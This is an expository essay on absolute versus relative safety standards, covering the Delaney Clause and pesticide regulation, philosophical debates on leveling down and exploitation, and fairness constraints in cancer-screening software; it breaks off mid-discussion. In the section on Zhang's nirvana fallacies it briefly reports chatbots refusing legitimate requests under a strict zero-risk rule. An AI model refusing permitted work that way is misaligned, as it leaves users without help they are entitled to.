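# Absolute safety thresholds and AI systems that improve on the status quo

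## What absolute and relative safety standards require

Safety rules come in two forms. An *absolute threshold* is a fixed level of safety or fairness that a system must reach, regardless of the alternatives. A *relative standard* requires a system to match or outperform a stated alternative. The choice between them often makes little difference, because a product that is safe by a fixed measure is usually also safer than whatever it replaces. The choice matters when existing practice falls well short of the fixed level. A new product can then be much safer than the old one and still fail the absolute threshold, in which case people go on using the old one.

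### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress wrote an absolute standard into US food law. The Delaney Clause forbids regulators to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Congressman James Delaney of New York got it into the bill after the House committee had published its report. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opposed it, arguing that the bill already barred unsafe additives, so there was no need to single out cancer. This history comes from the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food: The Delaney Paradox* (1987), which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requested because the clause was complicating its control of pesticides.

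Pesticides came under the Delaney Clause when their residues counted as food additives. The EPA sets a "tolerance", a legal limit on residue, for each pesticide on each food crop. For raw crops, the law required the EPA to weigh the risk to consumers against the need for an adequate food supply. But some processing, such as drying hops, concentrates residues, and the law treated a concentrated residue as a food additive. The clause then applied, and no benefit could outweigh a cancer finding. The EPA's policy in such cases was to refuse the tolerance for the raw crop too, which kept the pesticide off that crop altogether.

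The burden of the Delaney Clause fell entirely on new pesticides. The National Research Council found that, as of 1987, the EPA had never used the clause to withdraw a tolerance it had already granted. The agency lacked adequate cancer data for many older chemicals. Newer ones came with full test results, and a bad result was enough for the EPA to reject them.

In 1983 Rhone-Poulenc applied to sell its fungicide fosetyl Al, which was widely used in Europe, for use on hops. Fosetyl Al had shown a weak tendency to cause tumors in animals, and the EPA estimated the added cancer risk from its residues on hops at 1 in 100 million or less. Hop growers were already spraying an older family of fungicides, the EBDCs, with an estimated risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The EPA rejected the application, citing the Delaney Clause, even though fosetyl Al's estimated cancer risk was at least a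 thousand times lower than that of the EBDCs.

To estimate the policy's effect across the whole diet, the National Research Council's committee calculated the cancer risk from 28 pesticides and found that about 90 percent of it came from tolerances the EPA had granted before 1978. The share was this high because the few cancer-causing pesticides that reached the market after 1978 were mostly weaker, and because the clause had kept others out. The council judged that refusing weak carcinogens had preserved the market share of stronger ones.

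The committee also compared alternative rules, this time assuming that each applied to old and new pesticides alike. Requiring zero risk in processed foods and the crops they come from, roughly the Delaney approach, would cut the estimated risk by 55 percent. A limit of 1 in a million on raw and processed food together would cut it by 98 percent, while withdrawing only 32 percent of the tolerances. The more lenient limit did better mostly because it covered more foods. Meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables, which carried about 45 percent of the risk, had no processed form under the EPA's guidelines, so the zero-risk rule did not apply to them. Requiring zero risk in *every* food would by definition have removed all of the estimated risk, but the committee objected that some crops and regions would have faced severe problems in controlling plant disease.

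These numbers are rough because the committee assumed that every residue was at its legal maximum and used upper-bound estimates of each chemical's potency. It told readers to look at the pattern and ignore the individual figures. Gold, Stern and colleagues (1997), in *Pesticide residues in food*, later compared the council's estimates with their own ranking of cancer hazards and investigated why the two disagreed. The EPA paid for the research, but several pesticide makers, including Rhone-Poulenc, helped pay for the National Research Council to publish it, which is a possible conflict of interest. These problems don't much weaken the hops comparison, because the gap is a factor of a thousand or more and both estimates came from the EPA.

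The clause could also raise cancer risk when regulators did apply it to existing products. The National Research Council described two hypothetical pesticides, X and Y, that do the same job on apples. X is the stronger carcinogen, but only Y concentrates slightly in processed apple products. The law could force the EPA to ban Y, and farmers would then switch to X, increasing cancer risk. The committee also analyzed fungicides, many of which substitute for one another, and found that withdrawing them one at a time could increase risk in some cases.

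The EPA had begun to apply the Delaney clause to older products, and in March 1996 it published decisions on which existing pesticide rules violated the clause. Congress then changed the law. According to a later EPA notice, the Food Quality Protection Act, signed on August 3, took effect at once and put all pesticide tolerances under a single new safety standard. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, describes the new cancer limit as one in a million for both raw and processed food, and traces the law to Les v. Reilly, a 1992 appeals court ruling that held the EPA to the letter of the clause. The clause survived for ordinary food additives. Turner was skeptical of the "so-called" paradox, and the old rules did allow some flexibility. In at least three cases the EPA had approved a pesticide because the tumors came from an impurity or a breakdown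 product rather than the active ingredient.

### Why regulators treat new risks more harshly

In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), the engineer and lawyer Peter Huber wrote that pesticides were one instance of a general pattern in which US agencies handle old and new hazards by different procedures. For old hazards, agencies set standards, under which a business carries on as before until the agency proves there is a problem and orders a change. New hazards go through screening, and nobody may sell the product until its maker has shown that it is safe.

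The burden of proof therefore changes sides. In 1980 the Supreme Court told the workplace safety agency, OSHA, that it had to demonstrate a significant risk before limiting benzene. The FDA, when it refuses a new food additive, can simply say that it doesn't know enough. Cost gets different treatment too. OSHA's limit on cotton dust had to be "feasible" for the textile industry, and the Court upheld a limit that by OSHA's own estimate would leave 15 percent of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease. Set that beside the 1 in 100 million that kept fosetyl Al off hops. (The agencies and statutes differ, and so do the diseases, but both were federal judgments about tolerable risk.)

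Huber gives a political explanation for why a legislature would want this. Cleaning up an old hazard costs identifiable companies money and takes familiar products away from consumers, and both groups complain. Keeping out a new product seems to harm no one, because the people who would have been better off with it never find out and so don't complain.

Huber thought that most new products substitute for something, and that the basic mistake was to assume they add to total risk. One of his examples is the sweetener aspartame, which the FDA took ten years to approve. The law did not allow the FDA to approve it merely because it was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. Huber wanted a single agency to regulate products that compete for the same use, and to compare their risks directly.

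His argument depends on the claim that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. He supports this with examples but no systematic evidence, and the pesticide data fit it imperfectly. Tolerances granted after 1978 for one insecticide, permethrin, accounted for slightly more than half of all the estimated risk from insecticides. If new products are only *usually* safer, somebody still has to check each one against some standard, and which standard to use remains an open question.

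### One system, two groups

Suppose a service, human or automated, makes mistakes that harm 8 of every 1,000 people in group A and 12 of every 1,000 in group B. A developer offers a new system that harms 3 of every 1,000 in group A and 9 of every 1,000 in group B. If the regulator rejects the new system, the current practice, or *status quo*, continues.

This is a *strict improvement*, a change that makes at least one affected group better off than under the status quo and none worse off. Both groups gain here, but the new system still fails an absolute threshold of 2 harms per 1,000. It also widens the gap between the groups from 4 to 6, because A gains more than B.

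The developer could close that gap by making the system worse for A, so that it harms 9 in each group. Compared with the new system as first offered, this version hurts A and doesn't help B. This is called *leveling down*, which means reaching equality by making a better-off group worse off while helping nobody. (The philosopher Derek Parfit's leveling-down objection to equality starts from cases like this.) The same version looks more defensible when compared with the status quo, since B drops from 12 harms to 9 while A rises only from 8 to 9. But someone who compares only those two options may not notice that B could have had the same gain without any added harm to A.

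Two more terms describe rules about groups. A *parity standard* judges a system by the gap that remains between groups. An *improvement standard* judges it by whether it leaves the protected group, here B, better off than before. The standards disagree about nearly everything:

| Standard | Status quo (A 8, B 12) | New system (A 3, B 9) | Leveled-down version (A 9, B 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold: at most 2 in each group | Fails, but stays in use if the rule covers only new systems | Fails | Fails |
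| Relative standard: neither group worse off than now | Is the point of comparison | Passes | Fails, because A is worse off |
| Parity standard: smallest gap wins | Gap of 4 | Gap of 6 | Wins with a gap of 0 |
| Improvement standard: B better off than now | Is the point of comparison | Passes | Passes |

If the leveled-down version were not an option, the parity standard would select the status quo, under which both groups suffer most. The improvement standard is also flawed because it is based only on outcomes for B, so it doesn't distinguish the new system from its leveled-down version. The failure under the absolute threshold depends on where the regulator set the limit. A limit of 10 would have allowed the new system and ruled out the status quo.

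Regulators can also get a relative standard wrong by choosing the wrong *baseline*, which is what they compare the new system with. The baseline can be the status quo, a competent human, an earlier model or a competitor's model. Suppose a competent human would harm 5 people in each group. Against that baseline, the new system passes for group A and fails for group B.

A system's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds relative to a baseline, also depends on which baseline is chosen. The new system's total risk is 3 and 9. Its marginal risk is minus 5 and minus 3 against the status quo, but plus 1 and plus 2 against a rival product that harms 2 and 7. This matters when AI companies write marginal risk into their safety policies, because the figure can change with the baseline while the system stays the same.

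Safety can also decline gradually when each system is compared only with the version before it, a problem called *baseline drift*. Suppose a rule accepts any update that is "about as safe" as the last version, which in practice means no more than one extra harm per 1,000 people. Group B starts at 9 harms per 1,000. After four updates that all pass, it can reach 13, which is worse than the 12 it suffered before the system existed. A rule that allowed no decline would prevent this in theory, but measurements always have some error, which can hide small declines.

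Finally, these figures are all rates, and total harm also depends on *exposure*, meaning how often people use a system and how much they trust it to do. With 1,000 people in each group, the status quo harms 20 people and the new system harms 12. If the new system is cheap enough to reach 2,000 people in each group, it harms 24. Whether that is worse depends on what would have happened to the extra 2,000 people without it. They may have had no service, which can also be harmful, or they may have been fine.

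### Real alternatives and ideal ones

Critics of absolute thresholds generally object to what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana approach" in 1969, in which people compare the real world with an ideal one, find differences, and conclude that the real arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz was criticizing the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in research compared with the ideal and that government or some other nonprofit body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that to show government would do better, somebody has to study government as well as the faults of private firms.

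Jiawei Zhang's *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) applies Demsetz's three fallacies to AI policy. The first is to assume that the grass is greener on the other side. Zhang finds it among people who call for human oversight because machines make errors, but don't examine how well human overseers perform. The second is to forget that safeguards have downsides. Zhang reads Article 4 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI as a zero-risk standard, so strict that chatbots refuse legitimate requests. The third is to suppose that people could be different. Zhang finds it among critics who want AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than anyone expects of human decision-makers, whose brains are not transparent either.

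This is hard to fault as a demand for comparison. In the two-group example, a regulator who rejects the new system for missing a limit of 2 has compared it with a system that nobody is offering. But the demand applies equally to people who favor the new technology. Human errors don't prove that a machine will do better, just as machine errors don't prove that human oversight helps. Zhang is less careful about claims in favor of the technology, writing that AI companies under sufficient market pressure will go on reducing risks "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", which is a fairly idealized picture of a market. Zhang disclaims any challenge to the conclusions of particular proposals. That seems right, because a regulator who accepts Demsetz's point about what to compare still has to make the comparison.

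### When refusal might produce something better

Defenders of absolute thresholds can reply that the system on offer isn't the only one possible. If a developer knows that 3 and 9 will fail, it may keep working and return with 2 and 2, a system that nobody would have built if the regulator had accepted the first attempt.

The National Research Council reports that the EPA at first refused the insecticide permethrin for corn and soybeans because residues concentrated in the processed products. The manufacturer then proposed a longer wait between spraying and harvest, to give the residues time to break down below the level that standard tests could detect, and the EPA approved it. The council also questioned research directors at 20 pesticide companies and learned that firms facing a likely refusal often tried to change how farmers would use a product before giving up on it.

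For fungicides the pressure achieved much less. Most chemicals that kill fungi also damage genetic material, so it is hard to make one that doesn't cause cancer. In 15 years only four new fungicides had won more than 5 percent of sales on any food crop, even though companies spent nearly twice as much, relative to sales, on fungicide research as on research into other pesticides. The National Research Council could find no data showing whether the clause had led anyone to develop safer products. It did cite a study of the drug industry, which found that stricter rules had spurred innovation only in methods of compliance, such as better equipment for detecting residues. Fungicides from the 1940s and 1950s remained legal, cheap and effective, so their makers had little reason to improve them. Any new fungicide had to meet the stricter test and then compete on price with older products that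 had never passed it.

To test the reply, suppose there are 1,000 people in each group every year. The status quo harms 20 people a year, the new system would harm 12, and the improved version would harm 4. Each year of waiting therefore means 8 more people harmed than under the new system, and each year with the improved version means 8 fewer. If the improvement takes three years, refusal breaks even at the end of the sixth year and results in fewer total harms after that. But this assumes that the developer would have stopped improving the system once it was approved. If the developer would have reached 2 harms per group in three years anyway, refusal causes 24 extra harms and prevents none. If refusal makes the developer leave the market, 8 more people are harmed each year for as long as the status quo lasts.

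Neither form of standard is right in general, so each case has to be judged separately, using the same three questions. The first is what happens if the regulator rejects the system. For hops, the alternative was a fungicide at least a thousand times riskier, but elsewhere it might be a competent professional, a better product next year, or no service at all. The second is who bears the remaining harm. The new system in the example is better for everyone but still leaves B with three times A's rate of harm. The third is whether the baseline changes. The old pesticides hardly changed in decades, which made them easy to compare with, whereas a baseline of "the previous version" changes with every release.

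## Can it be wrong to adopt something that is better for everyone?

A strict improvement leaves nobody worse off, so it is hard to see why anyone would object to it. Philosophers have looked for objections in the inequality it can leave behind, and in the conduct of people who do some good when they could easily have done more.

### The leveling-down objection

In the two-group example, the new system harms fewer people in both groups but widens the gap between them. That counts against it if inequality is bad in itself. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls people who think so Telic Egalitarians. (Deontic Egalitarians think that people should sometimes distribute things equally, usually for reasons of justice, but they see nothing bad in an inequality that nobody produced.)

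To isolate the Telic idea, Parfit imagines a world in which half of humanity lives at a level of 100 and half at 200, with an ocean between them and neither half aware of the other. He asks whether it would be better if everyone lived at 140, which would lower the average from 150. Since the two groups never meet, the inequality can't cause envy or give one group power over the other. Anyone who says yes because of the inequality must therefore think it is bad in itself.

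The leveling-down objection is that this belief has an absurd consequence. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it is always good in one way. Suppose half of all people are blind and a disaster blinds the other half. Everyone is now equal and nobody is better off, yet a Telic Egalitarian has to say that the change is in one way good. Parfit points out that the objector must claim it is not good in any way. Saying only that blinding people would be wrong isn't enough, because egalitarians agree. They care about welfare as well as equality, and they can say that the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality.

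In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but thinks we still shouldn't blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Temkin argues that pursuing justice, freedom or utility alone would also have terrible results, and nobody abandons those ideals for that reason. Parfit (2012) later replied that this defence isn't enough, because a moral theory can reach the right verdicts overall and still be mistaken about which facts count as reasons.

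Temkin also attacks the assumption that makes the consequence look absurd, which he calls the Slogan. According to the Slogan, a change can make things worse in some way only if it is in some way worse for somebody. His first counterexample compares two afterlives. In one, saints fare well and sinners badly, as each deserves. In the other, the saints do no worse, but the sinners do better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, yet most people would think something had gone wrong. His second counterexample borrows a problem of Parfit's. One generation can use up its resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later who would have better lives. Using up the resources seems worse, even though it doesn't make the children born under that policy worse off, since waiting would have produced different children.

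The philosopher John Broome replied to the saints example that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin then imagined a world containing only flourishing sinners, which he argued is still unjust, though the injustice is hardly bad for them. Broome denied that this world is unjust, because he thinks desert concerns only how people should fare relative to one another. Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan more broadly, arguing that freedom, rights and virtue can all be explained by what they do for people, whereas equality of outcome cannot.

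Refuting the Slogan may not be enough to defeat the levelling-down objection. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) argues that the objection can rest on a different principle, one that allows some ideals to matter even when they benefit nobody. This seems right, since a person can think that murderers shouldn't flourish and still see nothing good in a disaster that blinds people. Parfit thought the objection had more force than the Slogan, and judged it strong but not decisive.

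Most of this dispute makes no difference to a regulator. Those whom Parfit calls Moderate Egalitarians regret the inequality in a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200, but think it better on balance than a world with everyone at 100. They can still reject a move from everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, where the better-off gain more than three times what the worse-off lose. But when nobody loses, inequality can grow only because somebody gains, so a large increase in inequality always comes with a large benefit. Only a Strong Egalitarian, who thinks inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for no one, could reject a strict improvement for the sake of equality alone. Few people hold that view, and Temkin's argument doesn't depend on it.

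A regulator might instead worry about the effects of a wider gap. For example, group A's better service might help its members get jobs that members of group B would otherwise have got. In that case, group B has suffered a loss that the harm figures don't include, so the change was not a strict improvement.

### What priority and sufficiency imply for a threshold

Parfit's alternative is the *priority view*, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. How much a benefit matters doesn't depend on how well off other people are, which distinguishes the view from a concern for equality. Parfit compares this to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On the priority view, there is nothing good about leveling down, since it benefits nobody.

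Temkin thinks the priority view has a related problem, and credits the argument to the philosopher Ingmar Persson. Suppose a benefit can go to a rich person or a poor one. On the priority view, giving it to the poor person produces the better outcome, even though the rich person would benefit just as much. The goodness of an outcome therefore depends on more than how much it benefits people. That is awkward for anyone who adopted the view because they thought only benefits to people counted, though the view still avoids the leveling-down objection.

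On the priority view, no particular level of safety has special importance. Cutting group B's harms from 12 per 1,000 to 9 is valuable even if the legal limit is 2, and it is more valuable than the same cut for people who are better off. A fixed limit can still be useful for getting developers to do better, but then the case for it depends on whether it works. The view also supports some changes that make some people worse off. In Parfit's divided world, moving everyone to 140 means a loss of 60 for each better-off person and a gain of 40 for each worse-off person, and someone who gives enough priority to the worse-off will favor the move.

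Harry Frankfurt's *sufficiency view* seems a more natural basis for an absolute threshold. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Frankfurt argued that we should care whether people have enough, not whether they have the same amount. Suppose ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and only 40 units are available. If everyone got four units, they would all die, but unequal shares could save eight people. The sufficiency view also avoids the leveling-down objection, because taking things from people who have enough doesn't give anyone else enough.

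But Frankfurt's threshold applies to how people's lives go, whereas a safety limit applies to a product, and a product that misses its limit can still bring people closer to having enough than any alternative would. Counting only how many people reach the threshold also implies that a treatment achieves nothing if it relieves most of someone's pain but leaves them just below the line. That makes sense in the medicine example, where a patient dies with either three units or four, but with most injuries a partial improvement still helps.

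Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* combines the two views. Below a threshold, benefits matter more the worse off people are, and above it nobody has special priority. A regulator using this threshold would help people below it first, and moving them closer to it would plainly be worthwhile. Even a cruder version, which counts only the people who cross the threshold, gives no reason to prefer the status quo to an improvement when both leave everyone below it, because it treats the two as equally bad.

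### Exploitation and the nonworseness claim

The conduct of whoever offers a strict improvement might be a good reason to reject it, even if the outcome is not. The closest parallel in moral philosophy is exploitation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines as taking unfair advantage of someone. An exploitative deal can leave both sides better off. John Locke gave the example of a merchant who charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. The captain would rather pay than sink, but Locke thought the price unjust.

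In his 1996 book on exploitation, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed what he called the *nonworseness claim*, which holds that if both parties consent to a deal and both benefit, making the deal cannot be morally worse than not making it. Wertheimer himself rejected the claim, as Faraci (2019) points out in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*. Berkey notes in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* that some versions of the claim also require that the deal harm no third party.

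The claim is attractive because denying it has a strange implication. In *The Exploitation Problem*, the philosopher Joe Horton (2019) imagines a stranger, whom later writers call Bob, who needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You could give him the money, keep it, or pay it to him for working 100 days in your sweatshop, 16 hours a day with no days off. He would accept the job. It seems permissible to keep your money but wrong to offer Bob the job. If people should always choose a permissible act over a wrong one, then you should let Bob go blind rather than employ him.

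Some philosophers conclude that the job offer isn't wrong. In *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, Benjamin Ferguson argues that both sides give valid consent in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if such consent makes an act permissible, these cases are not wrong. But this argument seems to excuse the anchor merchant too, unless the captain's consent is invalid.

Horton answers that keeping the money is wrong too. Bob's labor is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could offer him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. Horton thinks you have to spare someone serious harm if you can do so without making anyone worse off. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz objects that a break-even deal may not be available. In Hong Kong, many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the territory if they quit and can't find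 a new employer within two weeks. Muñoz regards this as exploitation, but doubts that the government could work out which kinder policy would cost it nothing, or get one adopted. The job would still seem wrong in such cases, so an answer to the puzzle shouldn't depend on a break-even deal being available.

### The all or nothing problem

Muñoz finds an example in another of Horton's puzzles, from *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, hold open a small escape route and save one child, or hold open a larger one and save both. Holding open either route will crush both your arms. Given that injury, doing nothing seems permissible. Saving only one child seems wrong, since you could save the other without any further injury. It seems to follow that someone who isn't going to save both should save neither, and that can't be right.

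Horton's solution depends on what the rescuer is willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you can't use losing your arms as an excuse for not saving both. If you won't save both, you should do the next best thing and save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sees two difficulties with this solution. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond the call of duty, because their willingness had already made the sacrifice a duty. It also implies that a person who was willing to help but didn't has done wrong, while a person who was never willing has not.

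Pummer instead rejects the principle that a permissible act is always preferable to a wrong one. The principle works in ordinary cases. For example, if you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing rather than something nasty. But it fails when the sacrifice is large. Suppose that by dying painfully you could save a hundred children, or save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. You may refuse to do either, because the sacrifice is so large. Saving only the hundred is wrong, because saving the foot as well requires no further sacrifice. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who won't save the foot that they must therefore let the hundred children die.

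Pummer replaces the principle with *conditional permissions*. You should save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one. Muñoz explains why this is consistent. You have a special justification for protecting your own arms, which permits you to save nobody. It doesn't permit you to save one child rather than two, because you lose your arms either way. So an act can be wrong because a better one required the same sacrifice, and still be no worse than a permitted act. By the same reasoning, employing Bob on those terms can be wrong without being worse than leaving him to go blind.

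### What a regulator may conclude

An absolute threshold puts developers in much the same position as the rescuer in Horton's example. A developer may build nothing, or sell a system that meets the limit, but may not sell one that does some good but falls short. This can be a sound judgment of the developer. If a fix would have cost almost nothing, leaving it out may have been wrong, even though the developer had no duty to enter the market.

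The regulator is in a different position, because it decides whether *someone else* may do the partial good. It is like an official at the collapsing building who can block the small escape route. If the rescuer would then open the large one, blocking the small one saves one more child. If the rescuer would walk away, a child dies who would have been saved. Saving only one child is wrong in both cases, so the official can't decide on that basis whether to block the route. Faraci defends a similar position about employment, the Reasonable View, which holds that an employer can wrong a worker through a deal that benefits them both, and that outsiders may still have good reason not to prevent it.

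The regulator also lacks the rescuer's excuse for doing nothing. The rescuer may save nobody because saving anyone means losing both arms, but approving a product requires no comparable sacrifice from a regulator. Pummer thinks that if rescue required no sacrifice, you would have a duty to save both children, and if you didn't save both, a duty to save one. By the same reasoning, a regulator that cannot get the better system ought to accept the lesser one, rather than merely being permitted to.

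A regulator therefore has good reason to reject a system that is worse than the status quo, because rejection keeps the status quo. If a system improves on the status quo but is worse than one its maker could readily have built, the maker deserves criticism, but rejection is justified only if it is likely to get the better system built soon enough to make up for the harm in the meantime. If the better system isn't coming, rejection punishes the maker but also leaves people without the protection the lesser system would have given them. The regulator could instead fine the maker, or approve the system for two years and require the fix before renewal.

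Waiting also changes who benefits. In the simple version of Horton's case, the larger escape route saves the same child as the small one, plus another. Pummer also considers a version with six children, in which the same sacrifice can save either one child or the other five. Saving the five is better, but the sixth child dies. A regulator's choice to wait for a better system is closer to this second version, because the people harmed during the wait mostly get nothing from the later system. Waiting can still be right if it protects many more people, but it is no longer better for everyone.

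Calling a fix "readily" available requires evidence too. A developer knows better than a regulator what a fix would have cost, but has an obvious reason to exaggerate that cost. Muñoz's doubts about Hong Kong apply here. An outsider may be able to imagine a kinder policy, but that doesn't show it was possible without giving something else up.

The strongest argument for rejecting a strict improvement is still that the prospect of refusal can push developers to do better. Without that prospect, each developer can truthfully say that no better version is coming. To keep up the pressure, the regulator has to commit to rejecting some real improvements and occasionally do so, knowing that the rejection does harm in that case. This can be a good policy, but only if it produces better systems over many cases, and somebody has to check that it does. The National Research Council looked for that kind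 of evidence on the Delaney Clause and found none.

In rare cases, a developer's conduct may be bad enough to matter by itself. Pummer describes a case in which you could give up both your arms to save either one child's left arm or that same arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm might show such disrespect for the child left to die that it would be better to do nothing. A developer could show similar disrespect by deliberately excluding a group from a system's benefits when including it would have required no sacrifice. A regulator might reject that system even though the excluded group is no worse off than before. In Pummer's example, though, doing nothing means losing only the chance to save an arm. The more injuries a system would prevent, the harder it is to justify rejecting it on grounds of respect.

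### When less harm falls on different people

So far the new system has made nobody worse off, and a fall in total harm doesn't guarantee that. Imagine a service that harms 20 of its 1,000 users a year and poses no risk to the 1,000 people who live nearby. A new version harms 5 users and 5 neighbors. The total has halved, but the neighbors now face a risk they didn't have before, for the sake of other people. (The same question arises on the roads if crashes fall overall but one kind of road user faces more of them.)

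The arguments for accepting a partial improvement don't apply to this case. The small escape route doesn't injure the second child, and the more careful versions of the nonworseness claim exclude deals that harm third parties. Parfit notes that many people think it wrong to kill one person to save many from a natural threat, even though more deaths would be the worse outcome. They might say that the person has a right not to be injured, or that the killing uses the person as a means. The service doesn't use the neighbors as a means, since it would help its users just as much if the neighbors lived somewhere else, but the neighbors can still complain of the injury. Their complaint is weaker if they share in the gain. For example, pedestrians generally accept the danger from ambulances because they may need one someday.

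A change in who gets injured is not enough to give someone this complaint. If a system cuts everyone's risk from 12 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000, some of the people it injures would have been unharmed under the old practice. They are unlucky, but the change lowered their risk too. If injuring different people were enough to condemn a system, almost no practice could ever be replaced.

A group's average risk can also fall while the risk to some of its members rises. Group B's rate could fall from 12 per 1,000 to 9 while the rate for its oldest tenth tripled, from 10 to 30. Judged by the group figures, this would still be a strict improvement. A regulator can look for such shifts by dividing people into smaller groups, but if the groups are small enough, almost any change makes at least one of them worse off. The regulator therefore has to decide which groups to check and how large an increase in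 risk to accept for any of them.

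## Cancer screening: equal error rates reached by harming one group

Someone has to decide which errors to compare, as well as which groups to check. Machine learning researchers have proposed several formal measures of fairness between groups, most of which are parity standards that measure only the size of the gap. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many of these measures lead to leveling down in practice. One of their examples is lung cancer screening software. They give no figures for it, so the numbers below are hypothetical.

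A hospital screens 10,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 100 people in each group have lung cancer. Software gives everyone a risk score based on a chest scan, and the hospital calls back anyone whose score is above a cutoff. The scores are less reliable for B, perhaps because the developer trained the software mostly on scans from A. The software finds 90 of the 100 cancers in A but only 70 in B, and it raises 350 false alarms in each group.

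### What counts as equal

Whether this software is fair depends on the measure. The table shows five common ones, following the definitions in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) and *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026).

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all people flagged | 4.4% | 4.2% |
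| Equal opportunity | Share of people with cancer flagged (the true positive rate, or recall) | 90% | 70% |
| Predictive equality | Share of healthy people flagged (the false positive rate) | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Equalized odds | Both the true and the false positive rate | 90% and 3.5% | 70% and 3.5% |
| Accuracy parity | Share of all people classified correctly | 96.4% | 96.2% |

The software satisfies predictive equality exactly and nearly satisfies demographic parity and equal accuracy, even though it misses three times as many cancers in B. Cancer is rare, so most errors are false alarms, and the missed cases barely change the overall error rate. Equal opportunity is the natural measure here, since a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

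Demographic parity would be a particularly bad choice if cancer were more common in one group, because the hospital would have to call back the same share of each group. It would then either miss cancers in the group with more of them or alarm healthy people in the other. Tan and colleagues also use *max-min fairness*, which minimizes the highest group error rate, regardless of the gaps between groups. This is closer to the priority view than to equality.

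### How closing the gap can mean missing more cancers

Developers usually treat fairness as a constraint. As *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) explains, they look for the model that performs best overall among those that meet a fairness requirement, such as a maximum gap in accuracy between groups. A model can meet this requirement equally well by raising B's results or by lowering A's. Which one happens depends on how each change affects the model's overall performance.

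Suppose the hospital considers one missed cancer as bad as 20 false alarms. Each group's penalty is then its number of false alarms plus 20 times its number of missed cancers. The hospital can set a separate cutoff for each group, and has three settings to choose from:

| Cancers found, out of 100 | False alarms in A | Penalty in A | False alarms in B | Penalty in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 660 | 350 | 950 |
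| 80 | 200 | 600 | 650 | 1,050 |
| 90 | 350 | 550 | 1,250 | 1,450 |

Without a fairness rule, the lowest total penalty is 1,500, which comes from finding 90 cancers in A and 70 in B. Finding 10 more in B would reduce the penalty for missed cancers by 200 but add 300 false alarms.

Now the hospital requires equal true positive rates. Finding 70 cancers in each group gives a total penalty of 1,610, finding 80 gives 1,650, and finding 90 gives 2,000. The optimizer, the part of the program that searches for the lowest penalty, therefore selects 70. Missed cancers in A rise from 10 to 30, while B still has 30. Group A has 290 fewer false alarms, but it is worse off by the hospital's weights, and B is no better off. For every million people screened from group A, the program would miss 2,000 more cancers.

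The outcome changes if the hospital gives missed cancers more weight. If a missed cancer is as bad as 25 false alarms, the best equal setting detects 80 cancers in each group, so A loses 10 detected cancers and B gains 10. If it is as bad as 40 false alarms, the software would find 90 in A and 80 in B even without a fairness rule, and the best way to equalize them is to raise B to 90. Leveling down therefore results partly from undervaluing missed cancers, the harm that the fairness rule was supposed to address. Plain accuracy undervalues them badly because it gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. As Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) point out in *OxEnsemble*, a system that calls everyone healthy can be highly accurate and satisfy equal opportunity perfectly. In this example, it would be 99 percent accurate and miss all 200 cancers.

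In practice a developer may start by helping the worse-off group and only later harm the other one. *Unfair Fairness*, an Oxford Internet Institute website based on research by members of its team, illustrates this with software that judges use in bail decisions. The software wrongly rates too many Black defendants as likely to reoffend. The developer can narrow the gap in error rates with white defendants by changing the least certain high-risk ratings of Black defendants to low risk, but each change risks mislabeling someone who really is high risk. Once the developer decides that there are too many such mistakes, the only way to close any remaining gap is to change some white defendants from low risk to high. Some of them then wait for trial in jail, and no Black defendant is better off.

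### When the software cannot use group membership

The hospital could set separate cutoffs only because it knew each patient's group. Yang and colleagues studied how much this knowledge matters. In their model, a system estimates the probability *p* that a person has cancer, for example, or will repay a loan. It selects everyone for whom *p* is above a cutoff *c*, which depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. (If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, *c* is 1/21, or about 5 percent.) They assume that the system's estimates equal the true probabilities, so their results describe the best possible system, and any harm they find comes from the fairness rule rather than from poor data or training.

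A limit on the gap between groups changes the rule to

select if *p* > *c* + λ*v*,

where *v* measures how strongly the available information points to one group or the other, and λ is a number just large enough to bring the gap within the limit. This covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, with a different formula for *v* in each case.
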